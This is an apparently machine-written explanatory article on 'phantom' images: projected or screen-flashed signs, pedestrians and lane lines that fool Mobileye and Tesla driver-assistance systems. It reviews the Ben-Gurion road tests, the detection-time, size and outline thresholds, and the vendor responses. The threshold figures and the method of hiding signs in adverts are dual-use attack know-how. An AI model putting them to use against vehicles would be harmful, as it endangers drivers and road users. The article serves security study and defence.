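# Phantom images projected or flashed at driver-assistance systems

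## Phantom images and how a driver-assistance system reads the road

In a test, researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel played an advertisement on a screen near a road, with a stop sign that appeared for a fraction of a second. A Tesla Model X travelling under Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, detected the sign and stopped in the middle of the road. The stop sign was a phantom, which is a flat projected or displayed picture that a driver-assistance system treats as the real object. Phantoms can show road signs, lane markings, cars or pedestrians, and can come from a projector, a drone carrying one, or a digital billboard. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, who ran the test, use the term split-second phantom for one that appears so briefly, well under a second, that a driver is unlikely to notice it.

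A driver-assistance system (ADAS) is equipment in a car that warns the driver or steers, brakes or accelerates while the driver remains responsible. A production system is one that the public can buy, rather than a research model or a test vehicle. Engineers grade driving automation in levels from 0 to 5, but for phantoms the useful distinction is between devices that only warn the driver and devices that control the car. The Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on with a windscreen camera and a small display, is a Level 0 device. According to Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above*, this means that it informs the driver but does not steer, brake or accelerate. A phantom can make it show a false speed limit, which can cause harm only if the driver believes the display. Level 2 systems such as Autopilot do the driving but still need a person's attention. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks* (2023) treats automatic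 emergency braking as a separate safety feature, and a car with no other automation may have it. If a system controls the brakes, a phantom can slow the car before the driver has judged whether anything is there.

### From camera frame to brake

A car's camera delivers a stream of still frames, commonly 30 a second. Automatic exposure control first sets how much light reaches the sensor by changing the aperture or the exposure time. Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) point out in *GhostImage* that a strong light aimed at the camera can cause exposure control to darken the rest of the picture, making any image the light carries stand out more.

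Each frame then goes to the object detector, a neural network that draws a box around every object it finds and labels it, for example as "pedestrian" or "stop sign". The detector processes each frame separately, and a tracker links the detections across frames. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual tracker design. For every known object, the tracker stores an estimated position and velocity, predicts where the object should be in the next frame, and matches that prediction to the new detection that overlaps it best. The tracker adds a new object only after the detector has found it in *H* consecutive frames, and drops an old one only after *R* frames without a match. The paper uses settings from earlier work, *H* = 0.2 × frame rate and *R* = 2 × frame rate, which at 30 frames a second give 6 frames (0.2 seconds) and 60 frames (2 seconds).

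These numbers help explain why a brief phantom can work. With these settings, the tracker discards a flash that lasts a single frame as a stray error. But if the detector registers a false object for a fifth of a second, the tracker accepts it and keeps it for two seconds after the image disappears. Manufacturers do not publish their own thresholds, so these figures show only the order of magnitude.

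Some production systems remember road signs for much longer than that. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) parked four cars of model years 2023 and 2024 in front of a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory throughout and cleared or updated their display only when they passed its location. The signs were physical and the researchers judged the result by the dashboard display, so the experiment does not show that a car would brake for a phantom. Because such a car remembers what it detects, an attacker needs only one false detection to add a sign, but must defeat every chance of detection until the car has gone by to hide a real one. If an attack has a one-in-five probability of working at each of ten independent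 chances, it works at least once in 89% of approaches (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>) and all ten times in about one in ten million.

The next stage is sensor fusion, which combines camera, radar, lidar (laser ranging) or ultrasonic readings into one account of the surroundings. A projected pedestrian has no body to reflect radar, so fusion could in principle reject it. The extra sensors help less with other phantoms, such as speed-limit signs, because radar cannot detect the number on a sign. Designers must also decide in advance which sensor prevails when readings conflict. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which the car acts on a visual detection even if radar and ultrasonic sensors detect nothing, but this is a guess about a closed system.

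The planner receives the combined list of objects, predicts how each will move, and decides whether to hold speed, brake or change course. A controller turns that decision into pedal and steering commands. In a Level 0 device, the chain ends in an icon or a beep. Errors can disappear at any of these stages. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, stress that a false object must persist over several frames and lie close to the car before it causes unnecessary braking. They also found that researchers had evaluated only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or localization under sensor fusion. Much of the literature therefore shows that a detector makes mistakes, but not whether a car would act on them. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also assume the modular chain described here and leave out cars in which one network maps camera images straight to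 driving commands, so their conclusions about where errors stop may not hold for those cars.

### Why a detector accepts a flat picture

A detector learns from labelled images of real streets to match features such as the shape of a sign, the edges of a car, or the outline and colours of a person. A projected stop sign has the same octagonal shape and lettering as a metal one. In any single frame, a flat picture of the right apparent size produces much the same pattern of pixels as the real object. Human drivers dismiss the projection because of other cues, such as its glow, bricks showing through it, or a position where nobody would put up a sign. A network could learn these cues too, but only from examples, and the usual training data contained no projections labelled as fake.

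Work on other kinds of deceptive image supports the general idea. *PHANTOM* (2025), whose name is a coincidence, concerns anamorphic images, which look right only from one position. Its images fooled several different detectors in a driving simulator, which the paper attributes to the edge, texture and spatial features that the detectors share. This explanation is plausible, but it is an interpretation of simulated results.

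Production devices do not necessarily check all of these features. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues projected speed-limit signs in various wrong colours, including plain black and white, and the 630 PRO accepted them all. It rejected all seven altered outlines, including a triangle, a star and an arrow. It misread some impossible speed limits, reporting 71 as 70 and 88 as 80, and ignored others, such as 27 and 43. This looks like feature matching based on shape alone, so the common claim that phantoms succeed because they match an object's colour does not hold for this device.

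Nassi and colleagues insist that phantoms are not bugs, in the sense of coding mistakes that a programmer can find and patch. The code does what its makers intended, but the models never learned to tell phantoms from real objects. This seems right for the object detector but fits the rest of the processing chain less well. How many frames a tracker requires, how long a sign stays in the car's memory and which sensor takes priority when two disagree are all engineering choices, and a manufacturer could change them without retraining the detector. Each change would have a drawback, since a car that waits longer for confirmation also reacts later to a real pedestrian.

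### Three routes for a false image

The oldest idea is to throw light on a surface such as a wall, a road or a hanging sheet. *VIPA* (2026), a study of projector attacks, breaks the process into steps that apply to any projected phantom. In simplified notation, let *x* be the picture that goes into the projector, *P*(*x*) the light that comes out, *s* the scene it falls on and *v* the camera's viewpoint. The camera then records

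*I* = *C*(*P*(*x*), *s*, *v*),

where *C* stands for everything the camera does to the light. The attacker chooses only *x*. Texture and daylight enter through *s*, and a moving car changes *v* from frame to frame, which is why a picture that looks perfect on a laptop may arrive at the detector faint or distorted.

A picture on a screen avoids some of these difficulties because a billboard already has a smooth, bright surface. It also gives an attacker less freedom, since the screen is fixed in place. Both methods change the scene itself, so any passing car can pick up the image and any passerby can see it.

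In lens injection, by contrast, the attacker sends light into the camera so that a chosen picture forms on the sensor without appearing on anything in the scene. Simply pointing a projector at the lens does not work, because the projected picture would overlap the target object in the camera's image only if the projector stood in front of that object. Man and colleagues instead used lens ghosts, the faint secondary images that arise when light reflects between the elements of a lens.

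Several related attacks fall outside all three routes. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) sorts physical attacks on cameras by whether the disturbance is in the scene, in light sent into the camera, or on the camera itself. Its own attack is of the last kind, a scratch on the lens that turns an ordinary bright light into a streak and causes errors in distance estimates. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) describes using pulsed light against cameras that merge several exposures into one frame. In its trials with a parked car, the light left a dark band across the image but added no object to it. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, inserted false stop signs through the network cable between camera and computer, without using light.

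*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) builds on earlier findings that vehicle cameras register infrared light, and presents an infrared display that can interfere with how a vehicle reads traffic signs. The display is hard to notice because people cannot see infrared light, not because it appears only briefly, as a split-second phantom does.

### Ordinary pictures, computed patterns and prints

A phantom in the basic sense is an ordinary picture, and a person who saw the projected stop sign would also call it a stop sign. A computed pattern is a picture optimised against a recognition model, and it may not resemble anything in particular. In the notation above, with *f* for the model, the attacker searches for an *x* such that *f* gives its highest score on the image *I* to a label the attacker chooses (a targeted attack), or to any label except the true one (an untargeted attack). *Experimental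 Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes a phantom as presenting "plausible false features" and using the model's intended function, while a computed pattern exploits the model's weaknesses.

The distinction affects how much the attacker has to know. A white-box attacker knows the model's internal workings, and a black-box attacker does not. Computed patterns are strongest in white-box attacks. Man and colleagues found higher success rates for an attacker who knew the classifier's structure and parameters than for one who had only studied the same type of camera. Production models are closed, so an attacker usually has to compute a pattern against a substitute model and then transfer it to the real one. Wang and colleagues tested such transfers with printed patches meant to hide signs. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, substitute model and car,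 28 had no effect. The average success rate was 6.67%, against 51.6% in the papers that had introduced the methods. Hiding a sign is harder than adding one, as explained above, so these figures do not apply directly to false signs. An ordinary picture of a sign does not depend on a substitute model, because every sign reader has to recognise signs.

Unlike a projected or on-screen phantom, a sticker on a sign stays in place, works on whichever car comes along, and remains for an investigator to find. Printed attacks can still be carried out remotely. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a hypothetical attacker who breaks into a printing house's network and hides a road sign in an advertisement before it goes to press. That paper uses the word phantom for any two-dimensional representation used to deceive an ADAS, including print. The narrower sense covers only phantoms made with light or screens,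 which are unusual because the attacker can switch them on for one car and off again.

### The attacker's means and aims

Nassi and colleagues assume an attacker with modest means who works remotely, using a drone with a projector or a hacked billboard. The attacker knows nothing about the model, needs no special expertise or long preparation, and leaves no evidence at the scene. In their Mobileye study, the attacker aims either to harm or manipulate a particular victim or to cause disorder among many cars in an area.

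Some of these assumptions are safer than others. The assumption that the attacker lacks knowledge of the model is the best supported, since the group worked on closed commercial products. "No special expertise" may be true of a projector, but the billboard version requires someone who can hack the billboard. The claim about evidence applies only to the roadside, and a car that stores its camera footage might well keep the frames that show the phantom. Lens injection requires considerably more, because Man and colleagues assume an attacker who can track and aim at the victim's camera.

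Researchers have studied these questions in several ways, which cover different parts of the chain from camera to brake. Road demonstrations test a complete production system, usually in only a few runs. Bench measurements vary a phantom's duration, size and brightness to find where detection begins. Laboratory optics experiments, including most work on computed patterns and lens injection, tend to go no further than the detector's output. Simulations and test vehicles show how a false detection affects steering and braking, but their software may differ from what manufacturers sell. Observations of ordinary traffic cover adverts, painted walls and unexplained braking, none of which requires an attacker. Researchers have also tested phantom detectors built on consistency checks, which test whether a detected object fits its lighting, setting, surface, depth, movement or other sensor readings.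 They measure such a detector by its true positive rate, the share of phantoms it catches, and its false positive rate, the share of real objects it wrongly rejects.

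## Road demonstrations on Mobileye and Tesla systems

Ben Nassi and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University have tested phantoms on two production systems in moving cars. They began in 2019 with the Mobileye 630 PRO, which can only warn a driver, then tested a Tesla Model X, which can brake and steer. The Mobileye tests show what such a device can mistake for a road sign. In the Tesla tests, the car acted on the phantoms, but the group's project page shows only one run of each test and does not give the number of attempts.

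### A false speed limit from a drone

In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) fitted a Mobileye 630 PRO to a Renault Captur and drove it through a built-up area while one of them flew a drone carrying a small projector. According to the 2021 version of the paper, the drone projected a speed-limit sign onto a building close to the passing car. The 630 PRO then displayed a limit of 90 km/h on a street where the real limit was 30 km/h. Neither version gives the car's speed on this run or the number of attempts. According to an Ars Technica report reprinted on the website of Cyber@BGU, the university's cyber-security group, the test took place on a narrow university street.

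Only a very inattentive driver would believe a limit of 90 on a campus lane. A smaller error, such as 50 in place of 30, would be easier to believe and so probably more dangerous. Nothing in the test suggests that the device would have treated such an error differently.

Three years later, for *bAdvertisement*, the group used the same device and the same model of car. They projected road signs onto the leaves of a tree and drove towards it on a closed road at about 25 km/h. The 630 PRO identified the projections as real signs. Leaves are an uneven, moving surface, and nobody would post a speed limit there, so the result is good evidence that the device did not check a sign's surroundings.

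The same paper describes a trial with a printed advertisement, which is not a phantom in the narrow sense but shows how little it took to trigger a false reading. The researchers took a lottery advert that displayed winning numbers in circles, changed one number from 35 to 30, and fixed a printed copy to the back of a car. They followed the car round a closed car park in the Renault, and the 630 PRO displayed a 30 km/h limit. In another run it displayed 50, a number already in the original advert, so that false reading did not depend on any alteration.

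### A projected pedestrian and projected lane lines

The first Tesla tests used a Model X with Hardware 2.5 (HW2.5), a version of Autopilot's computer and sensors. In January 2020, Security Affairs reproduced the group's project page, which described both tests. In one, the researchers projected a picture of a person onto a closed road. The car approached at 18 mph (29 km/h), detected the picture as a person and slowed to 14 mph (23 km/h).

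The Tesla result matters more than the Mobileye one, although the car slowed only slightly. For the car to brake, the false pedestrian had to pass through every stage between the camera and the brakes, including the tracker and any sensor fusion the car used. The page does not explain why the braking ended at 14 mph. The picture may have stopped looking like a person as the car came nearer, or the driver may have intervened.

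Press accounts made the test sound more dramatic. Cyber@BGU's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a reprint of a Wired article from October 2020, reports that the car stopped for a pedestrian that appeared for a fraction of a second. The project page reports that the car slowed down, and does not call the pedestrian a split-second phantom. The Wired article adds that the projections worked at night, when they were visible.

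In the Tesla tests, a team member held the projector instead of mounting it on a drone because of Israel's drone laws, according to Cyber@BGU's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a second Ars Technica article that the group reprinted. Ars Technica thought that a drone could have done the same job. The Mobileye test makes that plausible for a sign on a wall, but a picture on the road is harder. Nassi told the security news site Threatpost that projecting onto a vertical surface took no special effort, but that for the road the team had to reshape the picture to suit the car's viewpoint and brighten it because asphalt reflects poorly. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* describes the attack as needing no complex preparation. That is fair compared with computing a pattern to fool a model, but the group did not show that a hovering drone could keep a reshaped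 picture steady in front of a moving car.

In the lane test, the researchers projected lines that led towards the other side of the road. The Model X, on Autopilot, followed them across the yellow line into the oncoming lane. Ars Technica noted from the video that the driver then braked and took control. The project page doesn't give the speed or the number of runs. *bAdvertisement* cites earlier work in which another team used stickers on the road to draw a Tesla into the oncoming lane, so the weakness in lane detection was already known.

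The project page also shows a projected picture of a car that the HW2.5 system detected as a real car. The page reports no braking or steering in response, so this example is weaker evidence than the pedestrian example.

### A stop sign inside an advert

For the advert test, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues switched to a Model X with Hardware 3 (HW3), then Tesla's newest version. They explain in *Demo*, a two-part summary of method and result published in 2021, that they used a 42-inch television on a road at their university because they did not intend to hack a real billboard. They took a McDonald's advert from YouTube and inserted a stop sign in the upper left corner of the picture. The driver engaged Autopilot at the start of the road. When the sign appeared, the system identified it and the car stopped. *Demo* does not give the car's speed or the number of runs.

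The sources differ on how long the sign was visible. *Demo* gives 500 milliseconds. According to the opening summary of Nassi and colleagues' project page, a 125-millisecond stop sign was enough to stop the Tesla. The abstract of their 2020 conference paper gives only "a few milliseconds", which fits neither figure.

The shorter time probably applies to the Mobileye device. Ben-Gurion University (2020) announced in February of that year, months before the HW3 result became public, that the group had hidden a road sign in an advert for 125 milliseconds. Wired later reported that 125 milliseconds would fool the Mobileye, but that fooling the Tesla reliably took 420 milliseconds, a figure from the group's bench measurements. Moiseev (2021), in *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*, reported similar figures from a conference talk by the researchers, about 125 milliseconds for Mobileye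 and 400 for Tesla. The Tesla may also have stopped for a 125-millisecond sign, but 500 milliseconds is the better-supported figure for the test that *Demo* describes.

*Demo* reports that the sign occupied nine consecutive frames of the advert, which would last half a second only if the video ran at 18 frames a second. At 24 frames a second, the usual rate for film, they would last 375 milliseconds, and at 30 they would last 300. Either the frame count or the half-second duration may be slightly off.

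A person can see a stop sign in half a second if they are looking at it, so the researchers also had to consider where to put it. According to Cyber@BGU's Wired reprint, their algorithm looked for the blocks of pixels in each frame that would draw a viewer's eye, then chose a place for the sign among the "uninteresting" parts that remained. The method relies on viewers following the face, the product or the movement in an advert and taking in little of the corners. An object detector searches the whole frame and gives a stop sign in a dull corner as much weight as one in the middle.

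This reasoning is sound within limits, but neither *Demo* nor the Wired article reports a test that asked people watching the altered advert whether they had noticed anything. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told Wired that the driver "won't even notice at all". That may well be true of someone who is watching the road and only glances at the screen, but it is less certain for a passenger or for a driver who is looking at the advert when the sign appears.

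The lottery advert instead kept its altered number in view throughout. People did not recognise it as a road sign because a circled 30 looks normal in a list of winning numbers. An attacker who hides a sign this way does not have to flash it briefly, but must find an advert whose design already contains something similar.

It is also unclear whether the Tesla stopped for the stop sign or for the television showing it. *Demo* places the television "in the middle of the road", which could mean halfway along it or in the car's path. If it was in the car's path, Autopilot may have detected a solid obstacle as well as a sign. *Demo* reports that the system identified a stop sign before the car stopped, which favours the sign as the cause. A run with the same screen showing the unaltered advert would have removed the doubt, but *Demo* does not describe one.

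The researchers told Wired that they could easily adapt the technique to a digital billboard beside a highway, but they did not test this. A billboard is much larger than a television, which helps, but it usually stands further away and to one side, and traffic passes it faster. Stop signs are also out of place on a highway, and a driver-assistance system that used a map could take that into account.

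### Why the radar did not overrule the camera

The Model X tested had a forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors in addition to its cameras. Nassi and colleagues conclude that when the camera and these depth sensors disagreed, the car treated the phantom as real. On their project page, they qualify their "better safe than sorry" explanation with "probably", but in the October 2020 Wired article Nassi described it more firmly, as the approach Tesla had taken. The explanation remains the researchers' inference from how the car behaved, and Tesla's published replies do not address it.

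The inference is reasonable. Braking for a person who is not there is usually less dangerous than failing to brake for one who is, so a designer might well let the camera act alone. But the car's behaviour has other possible explanations. People reflect radar weakly, and automotive radar systems have often discounted stationary objects, because bridges, signposts and parked cars would otherwise cause constant false alarms. In such a system, the lack of a radar signal is weak evidence that the road is empty. Ultrasonic sensors have a range of only a few metres and would not normally detect a pedestrian until the car was very close. The software might therefore have had no conflict between sensors to resolve, and needed no policy for resolving one.

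The researchers could have helped separate these explanations by projecting the same person twice, once onto bare road and once with a radar reflector in the same place. If the car had braked harder with the reflector there, its software must have been giving some weight to the radar, something a single run with a flat picture cannot show.

Of the three Tesla demonstrations, only the one with the pedestrian provides much evidence for the claim in *Demo* that the car overruled its depth sensors. Real lane markings are flat paint, which radar and ultrasonic sensors cannot distinguish from projected lines. A real stop sign has some depth and may reflect radar, but only a camera can identify it as a stop sign. The television was also a solid object, so radar might have detected something in the right direction. The claim is therefore least secure for the test that the paper describes. The question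 matters less in practice for newer Teslas, since the company later removed radar from its cars.

Charlie Miller, then the lead security architect for autonomous vehicles at the robotaxi company Cruise, told Wired that the attacks would not have worked on most truly autonomous cars because they carry lidar, which measures distance and does not register the picture on a billboard. This argument is persuasive for a projected pedestrian, because lidar would detect an empty road, but it is harder to apply to the stop sign. Lidar would detect a flat panel where the sign appeared, much as it would for a real sign, and the car would still depend on a camera to read it. To reject the sign, the software would need to detect that the panel was too large or in the wrong place. The Ben-Gurion group did not test vehicles of this kind, so its experiments do not settle the question.

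Nassi replied to the general suggestion that a car that ignores anything its other sensors don't confirm "will probably have some accidents". Miller answered that companies with lidar-equipped vehicles had already solved that problem. They may both be right about the cars they had in mind. A car with several kinds of strong sensors can require confirmation without discarding as many real detections as a car that depends mainly on cameras would.

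### How Mobileye and Tesla replied

The group emailed both companies about its findings between early May and October 2019. According to Threatpost, it used their bug bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting security flaws. Neither company accepted that the researchers had found a vulnerability.

Mobileye's position is known mainly from a conference call with its senior executives that an Ars Technica reporter joined in 2019. The executives denied that the drone test was spoofing, a word they reserved for inputs that a person would not be expected to recognise as an attack. According to the reporter's summary, which Cyber@BGU reprinted, the company saw no flaw because the system had been shown an image of a street sign and had accepted it. Threatpost later printed almost the same words as a statement from Mobileye to the researchers, so the two accounts probably come from the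 same call.

Mobileye's definition of spoofing works reasonably well for a sign that stays on a wall, where any driver can see that it comes from a projector, but badly for split-second phantoms. A driver who never notices the sign cannot recognise it as an attack, so a sign that flashes for an eighth of a second seems to count as spoofing even under that definition.

The executives also argued that this level of image recognition would be good enough for semi-autonomous vehicles, because other inputs such as GPS would contradict a false sign. The reporter accepted the principle but doubted that it would help if several of the inputs were weak. The argument is strongest for false speed limits like the one in the drone test, because a stored limit for the street would show that 90 km/h was wrong. It is weaker for a phantom pedestrian, because GPS cannot show whether someone is in the road.

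The first of Tesla's two replies concerned an earlier demonstration in which the researchers had projected stop signs for a car whose software included an experimental stop-sign recogniser. Tesla told them that it could not comment on how a car behaves after "manual modifications to the internal configuration". According to Threatpost, the researchers answered that they had left that demonstration out of their paper because stop-sign recognition was not yet part of the product, and that they had done nothing to influence the braking or steering in the other tests.

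Tesla's objection is fair for the stop-sign demonstration, because testing a feature that the company has not released reveals little about the cars on the road. If the researchers' account of the pedestrian and lane tests is correct, the objection does not apply to them. Tesla does not dispute that account in its quoted reply.

Soon afterwards, in April 2020, Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, reported that the company had begun to release traffic-light and stop-sign control to members of its early-access programme. One driver's video showed a Model 3 stopping at a stop sign by itself. *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, in a version of Tesla's Model X manual, describes the function as a beta feature and warns that the car may also stop at green lights. Tesla was therefore offering stop-sign control to at least some customers by the time the advert test became public in October 2020.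 *Demo* does not name the software version in the test car, so it is unclear whether the car was running the released feature.

In its other reply, emailed shortly before the Wired article appeared, Tesla wrote that Autopilot is only for a fully attentive driver who has both hands on the wheel and is ready to take over. Mirsky responded that people do not use it that way, and that the threat needs a remedy regardless of Tesla's warnings.

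In January, a writer at Ars Technica had taken a view closer to Tesla's. He or she thought the car responded "pretty reasonably and well" to deliberate attempts to confuse it, and disagreed with how Nassi presented the work. In the writer's opinion, even the lane test went as it should, since the driver saw the car heading the wrong way and took control. The same article, as reprinted by Cyber@BGU, also contains the best evidence for Mirsky's side, a 2019 survey in which nearly half of the drivers questioned believed it was safe to take their hands off the wheel while Autopilot was on, and 6% thought they could take a nap.

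An attentive driver can correct a car that drifts towards the wrong lane, as the driver in the test did. Tesla's condition that drivers stay attentive therefore provides real protection against steering errors, if people keep to it. Attention helps less when a car brakes without warning, because the driver learns of the phantom only from the braking, and the person most at risk may be in the car behind. "Reasonable" is a defensible description of a harmless drop from 18 to 14 mph on an empty road, but it would be harder to defend for a full stop in the middle of a road with traffic following.

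### What a few staged runs can establish

On at least one run, the tracker, radar and planner in a Model X with HW2.5 failed to filter out a flat picture before it affected the brakes. One such run is enough to refute the claim, which a manufacturer could have made before these tests, that those components would prevent this. Because the Model X is a production car, the result also avoids the usual objection to laboratory work, that the system under attack is unlike anything on sale.

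The runs do not establish a success rate. If an attack works with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose we rule out any value of *p* that would make the observed successes less than 5% likely. One success in one attempt is then compatible with any rate from 5% upwards, three out of three with any rate above 37%, and ten out of ten with any rate above 74%. These limits also assume that the researchers reported every attempt. A video chosen to illustrate a successful attack does not show what happened in earlier runs, so the true rate on the road could be below these limits.

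The conditions also favoured the attack. The researchers chose the road, the time of day and the position of the screen or projector, there was no other traffic, and the reported speeds were low. Safety and the law left little alternative, so these conditions do not make the demonstrations misleading, but the results apply most directly to an attacker with similar control over the scene.

These tests give limited evidence of whether phantoms keep working as hardware changes. The group slowed a Tesla with HW2.5 using a projected pedestrian and stopped one with HW3 using a stop sign on a screen. Wired presented this as fooling a Tesla again after the upgrade, but the tests do not show that the same image works on both systems. The 2022 follow-up used the same Mobileye 630 PRO as in 2019, so it adds no evidence about newer hardware.

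Work on a different kind of false sign suggests that a change of hardware can strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. Researchers at the security company McAfee put tape on a physical speed-limit sign and fooled a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X, both of which had Mobileye cameras. Fortune (2020) reported that the researchers did not find the same vulnerability in Mobileye's latest camera system. McAfee added that Tesla's newest cars apparently did not rely on reading traffic signs. The tape makes a system misread a real sign, but a phantom does not depend on misreading, so a system that reads signs better might resist the tape and still accept a phantom.

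An informal test from October 2020 is weak evidence to the contrary. *Tesla Model 3 Traffic Sign Recognition Tricked With Fake Signs* (Loveday, 2020) describes how a British YouTube channel used fake road signs to change the speed limit that a Model 3 recognised and to create false stopping points. Evidently, some Teslas were reading signs again by then and could be misled by fake ones. Loveday does not describe the signs as projections, so the video does not repeat the Ben-Gurion tests.

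## Measurements of how long, how large and how bright a phantom must be

The Ben-Gurion researchers chose 500 milliseconds for the stop sign in their advert after measuring how long a sign had to stay on a screen before a Tesla Model X detected it. They had run similar tests on the Mobileye 630 PRO, varying the sign's duration, size, colour, outline and number, and the time of day. Many of the samples are small.

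### The Tesla duration test

The group projected stop signs onto a white screen 2 m in front of the car. The projector showed 24 frames a second, so each frame lasted about 42 milliseconds. The researchers made 24 videos, the first with the sign visible for one frame in every second, the next for two consecutive frames, and so on up to a sign that lasted the whole second. Within each video, the sign started one frame later each second, until it had appeared at every possible position within the second. The researchers shifted the start because a phantom on the road could appear at any point in the car's processing cycle.

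The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds (ten frames). The researchers attribute this to the need for driving systems to respond to road signs quickly and accurately. That explains why a car should accept a sign soon after it appears, but not why this car needed about four tenths of a second.

A phantom of *k* frames has 25 − *k* starting positions within a second, so a ten-frame sign appeared 15 times. The 5% rule applied earlier to the road runs gives a lower limit of 82% on the true detection rate, because 0.82<sup>15</sup> is about 0.05. The longer the phantom, the fewer times it appeared:

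| Frames | Duration | Showings | Lower limit if the car detected all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 417 ms | 15 | 82% |
| 12 | 500 ms | 13 | 79% |
| 18 | 750 ms | 7 | 65% |
| 24 | 1,000 ms | 1 | 5% |

A sign shown for longer should be at least as easy to detect as one shown briefly, so the low limits at the bottom of the table are not a reason to doubt that cars detect long phantoms. The limit for the ten-frame sign matters more, because a car that detected such signs 95% of the time would still have a 46% chance of detecting all 15 in a test. The measured threshold could therefore be a frame or two too short.

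The group does not mention repeats in its description of the test. If they did play each video three times and the car missed nothing, the ten-frame sign would have 45 successes and a lower limit of about 94%.

Even 15 showings may count as fewer than 15 independent trials, because successive ten-frame signs were only 15 frames (625 milliseconds) apart. The tracker settings described earlier, which come from research and not from Tesla, would keep an accepted object for two seconds. If the car kept objects that long, the previous sign would still be in its list when the next one appeared, and an observer would need a way to tell a new detection from an old one.

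The conditions also favoured detection, because at 2 m a projected sign can fill much of the camera's view, and a white screen shows a projection better than brick or leaves. A sign that is further away, smaller or fainter might need to be shown for longer. The result is best read as the time that was enough for detection under good conditions, and the test did not measure braking.

### The Mobileye thresholds

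Nassi and colleagues reported in 2019 that a phantom lasting 100 milliseconds could fool the 630 PRO, and that they could not fool it with a shorter one. They based this on "a few experiments", without saying how many. The 2021 version of the paper repeats the figure, which is slightly below the 125 milliseconds given in the later accounts mentioned above.

The two figures may describe the same behaviour. At 24 frames a second, a phantom can last 83 milliseconds (two frames) or 125 (three), but no length in between. If the later tests used the same kind of video as the Tesla test, a device with a true threshold of 100 milliseconds would first detect the phantom at three frames, and the researchers would record 125 milliseconds.

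### What could produce a threshold

According to Moiseev, self-driving systems have a trigger threshold so that dirt or debris on a lens does not cause a false alarm. The tracker rule described earlier would have this effect. If the software examines a new frame every *d* seconds and requires *m* consecutive detections, a phantom that lasts at least *m* × *d* seconds will always produce enough detections, and one that lasts (*m* − 1) × *d* seconds or less never will. Between those limits, whether it produces enough depends on when it starts relative to the camera's frames.

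As an illustration, a system that requires three detections and works at 30 frames a second would always accept a phantom lasting 100 milliseconds and never accept one lasting 67 milliseconds or less. At 10 frames a second, those limits would be 300 and 200 milliseconds. Requiring twelve detections at 30 frames a second or four at 10 would guarantee acceptance at the same duration, 400 milliseconds, so the Tesla threshold alone is not enough to identify which rule the car uses.

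Nassi and colleagues suggest that the frame rate of the Mobileye's sensor "probably" sets its threshold, but frame rate alone doesn't explain their result well. If one detection were enough and the device took ten frames a second, a 50-millisecond sign would coincide with a frame about half the time, so some short signs should have worked. None shown for less than 100 milliseconds did, which suggests that the device needs several detections. This is uncertain because there were few trials, and four attempts at 50 milliseconds would all fail by chance one time in 16.

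The camera may add to the delay. In *SLAP*, a study of patterns projected onto stop signs, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) found that their ordinary colour video camera took a few frames to register a new projection's colours at full strength. They did not measure a car's camera, but a similar lag there would weaken the first frames of any brief phantom.

### Thresholds as distances

A car at 60 km/h travels 16.7 m per second, so it covers 2.1 m in 125 milliseconds and 6.9 m in 416 milliseconds. At 25 km/h, the speed of the Mobileye tests, it covers 0.7 m in 100 milliseconds.

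These are the distances a car covers while the phantom is visible. They do not include the distance it travels while the system plans a response or applies the brakes. The tests measured how long the picture had to last, although Moiseev calls the 125-millisecond result a response time. A device could need a sign to be visible for 125 milliseconds and take longer than that to display the result.

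If a manufacturer doubled a threshold of 416 milliseconds to keep out brief phantoms, a car at 60 km/h would travel another 6.9 m before it accepted that a pedestrian who had just stepped into view was real, and a car at 110 km/h would travel another 12.7 m. An attacker could meet the new threshold by showing the picture for longer, although a phantom that lasts 0.8 seconds is harder to hide from a driver. A longer threshold would also not stop a projected sign that stays on a wall.

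### Size, outline and number

For most of the Mobileye tests, the researchers projected a speed-limit sign onto a white screen and drove towards it in the Renault. They tried five sizes. The device did not detect signs less than 16 cm in diameter, and it recognised larger ones from roughly 5 to 16 m away.

With so few sizes tested, 16 cm is a rough boundary, and it probably reflects how much of the camera's picture the sign occupied, which depends on the sign's diameter divided by its distance. A 16 cm sign at 5 m takes up as much of the picture as a 60 cm sign at about 19 m, so a small phantom can look like a normal sign further away. A single camera can't measure distance directly to tell them apart. A system could still compare the apparent distance with how fast the sign grows in the picture as the car approaches, but a split-second phantom leaves little time for that.

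The device accepted every colour tested and rejected all seven altered outlines, which suggests that it checks the outline first. A camera that recorded little colour would also explain the colour result. The outline rule may be specific to a region. The device rejected a rectangle, but speed-limit signs in the United States are rectangular, so a version sold there would need a different rule.

The number test gives a more detailed picture of how the device reads a sign. The researchers projected 21 values that they described as not used on real signs, and the device displayed a limit for only six:

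| Number on the projected sign | Limit the device displayed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 69 | 60 |
| 71 | 70 |
| 88 | 80 |
| 180 | 110 |
| 190 | 110 |

The system displayed nothing for 0 to 4, 6 to 9, 27, 43, 150, 160, 170 or 200. Nassi and colleagues conclude that the system classifies incorrect signs as similar real ones instead of ignoring them. Their results support this for six values and contradict it for the other 15.

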